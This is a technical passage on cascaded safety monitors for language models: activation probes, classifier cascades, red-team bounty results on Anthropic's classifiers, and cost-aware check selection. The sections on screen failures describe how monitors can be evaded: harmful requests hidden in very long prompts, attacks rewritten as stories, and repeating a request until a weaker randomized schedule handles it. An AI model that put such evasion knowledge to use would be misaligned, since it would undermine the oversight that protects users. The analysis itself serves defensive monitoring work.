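Google DeepMind tested a two-threshold cascade on a problem close to the running example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes built on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products. The cascade's second stage was a Gemini model with a fixed instruction to classify the prompt. Because the study classified prompts, its error rates may not carry over to checks on outputs, but the arithmetic of the cascade is the same.

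The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on nine sets of prompts chosen to differ from the training data. Four sets were harmless: two of ordinary traffic (short prompts and very long ones) and two of legitimate security questions (single messages and conversations). The other five contained attacks in short prompts, attacks in very long prompts, conversations that turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

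Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted average of the nine error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much more harm false alarms do on ordinary traffic than on questions that sound suspicious.

The table gives some of the results. The "selected probe" is the one the team chose for its cascades, and the averaging probe is a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt.

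| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, single security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
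| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

The published weighted errors don't quite match the stated weights. Recalculating them from the nine error rates reproduces the published totals only if a missed attack has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, Flash's weighted error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%. Flash has the lower error with either weight, but the gap is nearly twice as large with a weight of 5.

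In the cascade, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to the Gemini model. Kramár and colleagues first set the two cutoffs at equal distances from the probe's usual threshold, then found that choosing each cutoff separately works better.

Each pair of thresholds gives a cascade with its own error rate and number of calls to Flash. The useful pairs form a frontier, meaning that no other pair has both fewer calls and lower error. To find it, the team starts with Flash deciding every prompt, then gradually hands prompts to the probe, either those with the lowest scores, which the probe will clear, or those with the highest, which it will flag. At each step, the team picks whichever group adds the least error per Flash call saved. Error sometimes falls, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

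A service can get results between those of two threshold pairs by using one pair for part of its traffic and the other for the rest. In the running example, an operator with a budget of 0.78 units could run P, S and L on half the responses and only P and L on the other half, which would give about 89.3% coverage. Kramár and colleagues warn against choosing randomly between schedules for misuse checks, since an attacker could repeat a request until the weaker schedule handled it. The lowest-error point on the frontier never requires such a mixture.

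According to the paper's main figure, the best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. An appendix puts that share at about 3% for what appears to be the same cascade. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of about 2.6%, between the probe's error and Flash's. The cascade does better than both only because it keeps the probe's answer on prompts where the probe is accurate and sends Flash those that Flash is more likely to get right.

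Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly 2% of Flash's inference cost. This figure probably describes a different point on the frontier. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost at least 8% as much as using Flash alone, and sending 3% would cost at least 3% as much. The claims are compatible if the cheaper cascade makes slightly more errors than the best one, or if the prompts sent to Flash are unusually short.

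The evidence that cascades save compute is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce error. A probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language model, so a cascade that sends Flash a few percent of prompts will certainly save most of the compute. The 95% intervals for the error rates are wide and overlap for most of the cascades. They account for chance variation in training the probes and for the limited number of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best thresholds on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new prompts. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one parameter.

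A more capable second stage didn't help. The cascade with Flash performed better than the one with the more expensive Pro at every cost, even though the cost estimates left out most of Pro's reasoning. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on all four harmless sets but missed more attacks on all five attack sets. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to either model increased the error, because the model's wrong answers replaced correct decisions by the probe.

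### When the screen fails

A bad screen can ruin a cascade, as the study's long prompts show. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones. The long prompts hide a request among whole code repositories and can run to about a million tokens, so averaging over them leaves almost no trace of a harmful passage a few hundred tokens long. The selected probe instead looks for the highest score in any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3.03% of long attacks.

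Suppose each probe is the first check in a one-threshold cascade, Flash is the second, and both have the error rates in the table. With the averaging probe, the cascade catches at most 0.87% of long attacks, even though Flash alone catches 93.94%. Replacing Flash with a perfect reviewer wouldn't raise this limit, because the reviewer would never see the other attacks. With the selected probe, the cascade catches about 91% if the probe's mistakes and Flash's are independent. These rates come from thresholds set for probes working alone. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also escalate more harmless prompts.

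Language models used as screens can fail this way too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest language model in the study, missed 55.41% of long attacks but only 11.37% of short ones. An operator who tested either kind of screen on short prompts alone would badly overestimate how many attacks the cascade catches.

The failure is also hard to notice. Suppose the harmful responses in the running example change so that P flags only 20% of them instead of 95%. Coverage for P followed by L falls from 90% to 19%, but compute falls by less than 2% and false blocks stay the same. The only visible change is that L catches fewer harmful responses, which could equally mean that attacks have become rarer. To tell the two apart, the operator has to look at responses that P cleared.

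A screen's weaknesses matter more when attacks are deliberate. In a one-threshold cascade, an attacker only has to get past the weakest stage, because a single clean result is enough for release. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash, so a one-threshold cascade that used it as the screen would catch at most 57.5% of them. If Flash's mistakes were independent of the probe's, the cascade would catch only about 46%, compared with 79% for Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

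## Probes that reuse the guarded model's computation

A cascade runs its first check on every response, so an activation probe, which needs almost no extra compute, suits that position well.

### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers first trained small classifiers on activations to find out what information the layers contain. Kramár and colleagues trace this method to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A safety probe uses the same method to look for signs of harm.

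A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations at one token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The total *z*, called a logit, can be any number. The formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

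The estimate of 377,000 operations per token comes from counting the probe's weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all the layers has 188,416 weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. A separate classifier has to compute its own activations, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token for a model with 4 billion parameters. The probe therefore needs about 21,000 times less arithmetic than this classifier.

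This count excludes the time it takes to move data. When the team trained its probes, copying activations out of the processor's fast memory took so much longer than computing them that it was better to recompute them each time. A deployed probe should likewise run on the machine that already holds the activations. A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text therefore can't use probes. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so an operator who upgrades the model needs a new probe.

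### Combining the scores of many tokens

When a probe scores every token, the operator must combine the scores into one decision. Averaging them works badly on long texts, as the Gemini study showed. For example, if 997 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt score 0.1 and three in a row score 0.9, the average is only 0.102.

A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. In the version that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the final score is the highest value reached in the text. In the example, the moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8 over the three suspicious tokens. A single token at 0.9 would raise it only to 0.5, so an isolated spike is less likely to cause a false alarm. The program needs to store only one number between tokens.

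A third method adds a short question to the end of the prompt, such as whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the question's last token. By that point, the model has processed both the whole prompt and the question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests a 29-token addition on kinds of data absent from the probe's training data. The addition consistently improved detection of malicious prompts. Most of the improvement in ranking prompts came from the question's format, and even a question with no real content helped. Naming the categories, malicious and benign, helped the probe catch more attacks at low false positive rates.

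The added question takes extra compute because its tokens have to pass through the guarded model. By the same rule of two operations per parameter per token, 29 tokens take about 1.6 trillion operations in a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would use that much on a prompt of about 200 tokens. The question therefore takes less compute than a small classifier on long prompts but can take more on short ones.

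### Training a probe to wait for the harm

Training examples usually have one label for the whole exchange, prompt and answer together. This causes a problem for a probe that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one becomes dangerous. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the harmless paragraph's score towards 0.5.

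Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by changing how much each token counts in training. They average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, then weight each position in proportion to *e*ᶻ, where *z* is now the averaged logit. This gives nearly all the weight to positions that look harmful.

Suppose an answer has three positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table gives the standard training penalty for a yes-or-no prediction under each possible label.

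| True label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In a harmful exchange, the probe receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a harmless score, because it gives the dangerous part a high score later. In a harmless exchange, the penalty for the single high score is about three times as large as before. This suits a check that ends the response at the first alarm.

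In tests on past attacks, the probe with both the averaging and the weights let through the fewest attacks, and the one with neither let through the most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

### Anthropic's 2025 comparison of cheap monitors

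Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers on one task, detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from people attacking an earlier system. The main measure was coverage averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighted toward the low end.

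Another tested method falls between a probe and a separate classifier. It leaves the guarded model unchanged and trains a copy of its last layer to finish a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers run only once, and both the original last layer and the copy use the result.

| Check | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below a separate classifier at 0.6% |
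| Probe, moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers at 2% and 9% |
| Probe, added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as a separate classifier at 25% |

Of these probes, the retrained layer performed best for the computation it used, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on it. The retrained layer and the added question add some delay before the first word because they need extra computation after the prompt ends, while the other two probes add no delay.

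The study then used each low-compute check as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully trained copy of the guarded model as the second. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer both cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The better choice depends on the compute budget. If checking may use only 5% of the guarded model's compute, the retrained layer uses 4.25 percentage points, leaving enough to escalate 0.75% of prompts. The probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9%, and it was the better first stage at budgets below 5%.

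At some settings the cascade was slightly more accurate than its second stage alone, as in the Gemini study. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes.

The study tested probes only on prompts, not on answers as the model generates them. Three of the four compute figures are only illustrative, although a single layer or a probe must use far less compute than a whole model. The separate classifiers might have done better with more training.

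The most serious limit is that nobody attacked these checks directly. The attackers in the test data targeted other models with other safeguards and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2026 paper, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, addresses two of those limits. Its checks read answers as well as prompts, and paid red-teamers attacked the checks. The paper describes four systems, each meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

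The first system is Anthropic's reconstruction of its older design, with one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers. The second is an exchange classifier, the single prompt-and-answer check from the first section. It reads the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It needs no special training because the team found that its existing prompt classifier also worked well on exchanges. It uses more compute than the first system because a larger model reads the answers.

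The third system is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first is about a third the size of the second, which is a trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in the team's own test data.

The fourth is the production system. A linear probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates those above a threshold to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two logits:

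*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The table compares the four. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack method that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (older design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Found per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
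|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system has a worse refusal rate than the cascade of two classifiers, at about 500 responses per million compared with 360. Part of that gap may be due to differences in traffic. The production figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real traffic without acting on the scores.

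Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the production system's compute at roughly 1% of the guarded model's if that model is Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, because 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% is about 0.8%. The share would be higher for a smaller guarded model.

### Where the savings come from

The cascade formula reproduces most of these compute figures. In the third system, the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Average compute is therefore 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 of a second-stage run, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. In the production system, the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average is 0.055. The third system's average is 7.9 times as large, which matches the drop from 27.8%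 to 3.5%.

Most of this reduction comes from a first stage that uses less compute. Replacing the small classifier with a probe would have cut the average from 0.433 to 0.10 even if the probe had escalated as much traffic. Escalating less traffic lowered it further to 0.055.

Most of the earlier drop, from 150% to 27.8%, came from the updated Haiku 4.5 classifier, which would have used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier if it had run alone on all traffic. The cascade reduced compute by a further factor of only about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and the paper does not explain the difference. The updated classifier also accounts for part of the headline reduction of more than 40 times. Compared with running the updated classifier on all traffic, the production system uses about 14 times less compute by the published figures, or 18 times less by the formula.

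The paper also reports a 100-fold reduction in compute in a laboratory test on about 7,000 past exchanges with red-teamers. Because the second stage uses nearly all of a probe-first cascade's compute, this requires escalating only about 1% of traffic. The production system escalates more than five times as much, so operators can expect a reduction closer to 18-fold than 100-fold.

### Why combining the two scores helps

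In the cascades described earlier, the first check only decides whether to escalate, and the second makes the final decision alone. The production system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. Suppose it blocks a response when the weighted sum of the probe's and classifier's logits is above 0. The classifier gives an escalated exchange a logit of −2, which leans towards harmless, so a cascade that left the decision to the classifier would release the response. If the probe's logit is 1, the sum is −0.35 and the production system also releases it. If the probe's logit is 4, the sum is 1.3 and the production system blocks it.

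Averaging helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the checks multiplies that variance by (1 + *ρ*)/2. This removes 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

Two external classifiers tend to agree because both are language models reading the same text after similar training, whereas a probe uses the guarded model's own activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe and the small classifier ranked the red-teamers' exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe and small classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights worked almost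 as well for the probe and small classifier.

The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier on those exchanges and beat the smaller one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. These false alarms are a good reason to use the probe as a screen, since the second stage can correct many of them. But combining scores can't recover anything the probe fails to escalate, so the probe's misses still limit the whole system's coverage.

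### How strong the evidence on robustness is

The compute savings are large and follow from the design. The claim that the production system is also the most robust is based on one finding in 198,000 attempts, compared with five, two and thirteen findings for the other systems. If findings occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| System | Findings | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
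|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. If the production system were as vulnerable as the older design, red-teamers would have had about a 15% chance of finding so few of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities in the production system. The data provide no basis for ranking the three newer systems. If the production system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, the expected number of vulnerabilities found in 198,000 attempts would be less than two, and red-teamers found one.

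The result is clearer when the three newer systems are grouped. They had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading answers in the context of their prompts made the systems harder to break. There is little evidence that adding the probe made them harder still. There is also no sign that it made them weaker, which matters most to an operator who wants the lower cost.

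The intervals are probably too narrow, because attempts aren't independent. One skilled person may make thousands of them, and a single good idea can lead to several findings. The tests also changed between systems. Before testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading guides, and moved more of the prize money towards attacks that worked on every question. Better guidance should make red-teamers more effective, so the newer systems may be stronger than they look. But paying less for partial successes could lower the number of findings. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

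Discovery times don't show which system is harder to break either. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, which the paper presents as the longest minimum time for any system. But a system with thirteen discovery times will usually have a lower minimum than a system with one, even if the two are equally hard to break. The only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find.

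Nobody in the bounty program found an attack on the two-classifier cascade that worked on all eight questions in the required detail, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teamers also found no such attack on the production system in about 1,700 hours of testing, so the earlier experience suggests that these attacks are hard to find, not that none exist. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be right, but the red-teamers attacked the complete system, so we can't tell from their results how much the probe contributed.

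A check also has to be running to catch anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can let attacks through even when the classifiers work perfectly, and they recommend testing the system end to end. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger gap. According to Anthropic's risk report, its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

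### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic has since used the probe-first design for cybersecurity. On Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a probe screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained classifier, according to the security company NeuralTrust. The policy allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often a step towards an attack.

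When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, detect a cybersecurity task, the service answers with the less capable Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026). After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a weaker answer instead of no answer. This lowers *B*, the penalty for blocking a harmless output in the objective from the first section, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

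False positives remain the main difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that there is no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin because of the model's abilities, and is working to reduce the false positive rate.

Fable 5.2, announced in November 2026, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, which implies that cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, in which the older thresholds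 or classifiers stopped legitimate work.

Anthropic now also reuses the guarded model's computation for a slower kind of check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding, after each response, a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude has already stored its intermediate results for the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. Because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes, these figures measure agreement with it, not the share of all harmful conversations caught.

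In the running example, a 1% false positive rate would mean 9,990 false alarms for at most 1,000 catches. That is far too many for blocking but manageable for a list that reviewers work through by priority. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic uses self-assessment only to flag conversations for further investigation and leaves blocking to its real-time safeguards.

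## Choosing the next check from earlier results

The result of one check can determine which check runs next. For example, a service might send one suspicious response to a classifier trained on biology and another to a classifier trained on computer security. A cascade, by contrast, runs its checks in a fixed order, and each result determines only whether checking continues.

This is the problem of classification with costly features from the first section, also called active feature acquisition. For safety checks, each feature is a check's score or verdict, and obtaining it uses compute or adds delay. Nearly all the research uses medical records, images or tables of numbers, so it is better evidence about how the methods compare than about how much compute or time they would save in a safety system.

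### A series of decisions

Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, set the problem out as a sequence of decisions:

- The state is the set of results so far.
- The possible actions are to run one of the remaining checks, or to stop and decide.
- The objective is the earlier one, expected error plus *λ* times the total price of the checks.

In the running example, suppose that releasing a harmful response is as bad for the operator as using 100,000 units of compute, that blocking a harmless one is as bad as using 1,000, and that the checks' mistakes are independent within each class. P flags 950 harmful responses and 39,960 harmless ones, so a response it has just flagged has a 2.3% chance of being harmful. The table gives the expected loss from each action, in units of compute, if the operator chooses as well as possible afterwards.

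| Action after P flags the response | Expected cost (units) |
|---|---|
| Release it | 2,322 |
| Block it | 977 |
| Run L, then decide | 147 |
| Run S as a screen, then take the best next action | 148 |

Running L accounts for 30 of the 147 units. The other 117 come from its mistakes, mostly harmful responses that it clears. Running S first wastes one unit, because L is the best next step whether or not S flags the response.

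If P clears the response instead, the expected harm from releasing it is about 5 units. Even a flag from S would raise that to only about 26, which is less than L costs, so the operator should release the response without running S or L.

The program calculates these figures by working backwards. It first finds the best decision for every state in which all the checks have run, then for every state with one check left, and so on. A check that only flags or clears can be in one of three conditions (not run, flagged or cleared), so six checks have 3⁶ = 729 possible states and ten have 59,049. Aronsson and colleagues write that this exact method is feasible only for very small problems, which is why most of the research is about approximations. A medical dataset can have more than a hundred measurements, but a service with six checks is a very small problem, even if each check returns one of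 five score levels instead of a yes or no.

The probabilities are harder to get. If the checks' results are independent within each class (harmful or harmless), the next decision depends only on the current probability of harm and on which checks have already run. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate how often each combination of results occurs, and few services have enough harmful examples to do that well.

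### Greedy choice by information per unit of cost

The simplest approximation looks one step ahead. It estimates how much each remaining check would reduce uncertainty about whether the response is harmful, divides that by the resources the check uses, and runs the check with the highest ratio.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. When one response in a thousand is harmful, the uncertainty about a response is 0.0114 bits, because "harmless" is nearly always the right answer. The information from a check is how much its result reduces this uncertainty on average. A flag from P raises the uncertainty to 0.16 bits, which leaves more for later checks to remove.

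| Check | Information at the start | Per unit of compute | Information after P flags | Per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0041 bits | 0.41 | – | – |
| S, as a screen | 0.0021 bits | 0.0021 | 0.048 bits | 0.048 |
| L | 0.0087 bits | 0.00029 | 0.140 bits | 0.0047 |

The greedy rule correctly starts with P. After a flag, it picks S because S gives ten times as much information per unit as L, even though S can't change what the operator should do. This wastes only one unit per flagged response. The rule makes this mistake because information measures how much a result reduces uncertainty about harm and doesn't account for what the operator would lose by releasing or blocking the response.

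With dozens of measurements, nobody can tabulate the probabilities behind these figures. Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, therefore train a network to pick the next measurement directly:

1. Train a predictor to classify cases from incomplete data, hiding a random selection of measurements each time.
2. Give a second network, the policy, the measurements known so far and let it choose one more.
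3. Classify the case again with the new measurement, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

They prove that a perfectly trained policy makes the same choices as the greedy rule. Their version assumes all measurements require equal resources and takes the same number for every case.

Covert and colleagues tested it on six tabular datasets, three of them from emergency medicine. They compared it with methods that included five that choose one fixed set of measurements for all cases. The scores below are AUROC values averaged over budgets of one to ten measurements. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

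| Task | Greedy policy | Best fixed set | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93.9% | 92.3% | 85.9% |
| Particle physics | 94.5% | 92.8% | 69.2% |
| Diabetes | 96.0% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| Bleeding risk | 72.6% | 71.3% | 60.6% |
| Need for a breathing tube | 84.5% | 83.1% | 74.4% |
| Response to fluids | 86.6% | 83.3% | 78.1% |

The greedy policy beat the best fixed set on all six tasks, by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The study's three other adaptive methods lost to the best fixed set on every task. A badly trained policy can easily do worse than a fixed list, even though adapting to each case should help in principle. An operator should therefore compare any adaptive schedule with a well-chosen fixed one before deploying it.

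*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) extended the method to measurements with different prices. A network predicts how much each remaining measurement would reduce the prediction error, which is an estimate of the information it would add. The program takes the measurement with the highest ratio of information to price, and stops when no ratio is above a chosen minimum. It recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits using about 10 of 784 pixels on average. It classified photographs into ten classes with nearly 97% accuracy, using about 15 of 196 patches.

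In another experiment, they trained the program as if all prices were equal and gave it the true prices only when it was in use. This was slightly better than ignoring prices on one medical task and made almost no difference on the other. Training with the true prices worked better on both. An operator whose compute prices change a lot should probably retrain the policy with the new prices.

In the second experiment, the program had to classify microscope images of tissue from a few patches, and it also got a rough outline of each image without giving up any patches. The outline helped much more when the program used it to choose patches as well as to classify the image. The score from an activation probe likewise takes almost no extra compute, so it makes sense to use it both to choose the next check and to reach the final verdict.

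### Reinforcement learning

The greedy rule never looks beyond the next measurement. Reinforcement learning can, because it trains a program by trial and error on complete sequences of choices. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2017), in *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of it called Q-learning. The program practises on past cases for which every measurement is on file:

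1. It starts with no measurements and picks an action, sometimes at random so that it keeps exploring.
2. If it buys a measurement, it sees the value and receives a penalty of *λ* times the price.
3. If it classifies the case, it receives 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the case ends.
4. After each action, a network updates its estimate of the action's value, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next.

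Janisch and colleagues point out that an operator can replace the −1 with the actual penalty for each kind of mistake. With the penalties from the running example and *λ* set to 1, the estimated value of running L after a flag from P would settle at about −147, the same value we got by working backwards.

The program can also hand a case to an expensive outside classifier. Doing so is charged the same as taking all the remaining measurements. This works like escalation in a cascade, except that the program learns when to escalate. The outside classifier could be a reasoning reviewer or a person. On eight problems with 8 to 784 measurements each, the method performed about as well as the best algorithms designed for the task.

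Shim, Hwang and Yang (2017), in *Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less*, train the classifier together with the network that chooses which measurements to take, so the classifier learns from the kinds of measurement combinations it will receive in use. The two networks can share their early layers. In an artificial test with 10 useful measurements and 90 useless ones, sharing some layers gave higher accuracy with fewer measurements than sharing all or none. The paper also reports higher accuracy than earlier methods at lower measurement cost on several real datasets, including health records.

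Other groups have had less success with reinforcement learning. In Covert and colleagues' table, the reinforcement learning method, Opportunistic Learning, scored 5 to 24 points below the best fixed set. When a program learns mainly from the final outcome, it is hard to determine which of its earlier choices mattered. Safety data would make this worse. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a program trained on ordinary traffic can release everything and be right 99.9% of the time, so the training data would need many more harmful examples, with weights to correct for the changed proportion.

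### Looking up similar cases

A third approach does without both trial and error and a one-step rule. The Acquisition Conditioned Oracle, from Valancius, Lennon and Oliva (2023), in *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*, looks up similar past cases and works out which measurements would have helped with them:

1. Find the past cases most similar to the current one on the measurements known so far. Most of the experiments used five.
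2. For each possible set of further measurements, calculate the average error that the classifier would have made on those past cases, and add the weighted price of the set.
3. Choose the set with the lowest total. If buying nothing is best, stop and classify.
4. Otherwise, buy only the measurement in the set that would help most by itself, then start again with the new result.

Because the method evaluates whole sets of measurements, it can find two that are useless separately but decisive together. The greedy rule misses such pairs. The number of sets doubles with each additional measurement, so for large problems Valancius and colleagues try only a few thousand random ones. Six safety checks have only 63 non-empty combinations, so a program could try them all.

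The method did better than earlier ones, including Shim and colleagues' program, on an artificial dataset with 20 measurements and 8 classes. Valancius and colleagues also used it to choose which of two items of clothing to recommend to shoppers, based on more than a million records with 65 measurements each. When it used only 20 measurements per shopper, more than 90% of its recommendations matched those of a program that used all 65. They then trained a small model to copy the method's choices, and it did almost as well. A copy like this would be useful for blocking checks because it doesn't have to search past cases while a user waits.

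The rarity of harm is a problem here as well. In a sample of ordinary traffic, five similar cases will usually all be harmless, even for a response that P has flagged. If each case has a 2.3% chance of being harmful, about 89% of groups of five contain no harmful case, and the method would then estimate that further checks have no value. An operator would need far more than five similar cases for each response, or a large, properly weighted stock of harmful examples.

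### The topic check

Choosing checks greedily fails badly when a check is useful only because it shows which other check to run. Suppose half of a service's outputs concern biology and half concern cybersecurity, and 1 in 1,000 outputs in each half is harmful. Each subject has a specialist check that takes 10 units of time or compute. It is always right about outputs on its own subject and clears every output on the other. A topic check takes 1 unit and identifies the subject.

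The best plan is to run the topic check and then the matching specialist, which uses 11 units in total. The greedy rule misses this plan and starts with a specialist, say, biology. It skips the topic check because both subjects are equally risky, so learning the subject leaves the probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 and provides no information about harm.

Once the biology check has cleared the output, the topic check becomes informative, because an output about biology is now known to be safe. It provides 0.0005 bits for 1 unit. The cyber check would settle whether the output is safe, providing 0.0062 bits for 10 units, or 0.00062 bits per unit. Because this ratio is slightly higher, the greedy rule runs the cyber check next. The rule uses an average of 19.995 units, 82% more than the best plan.

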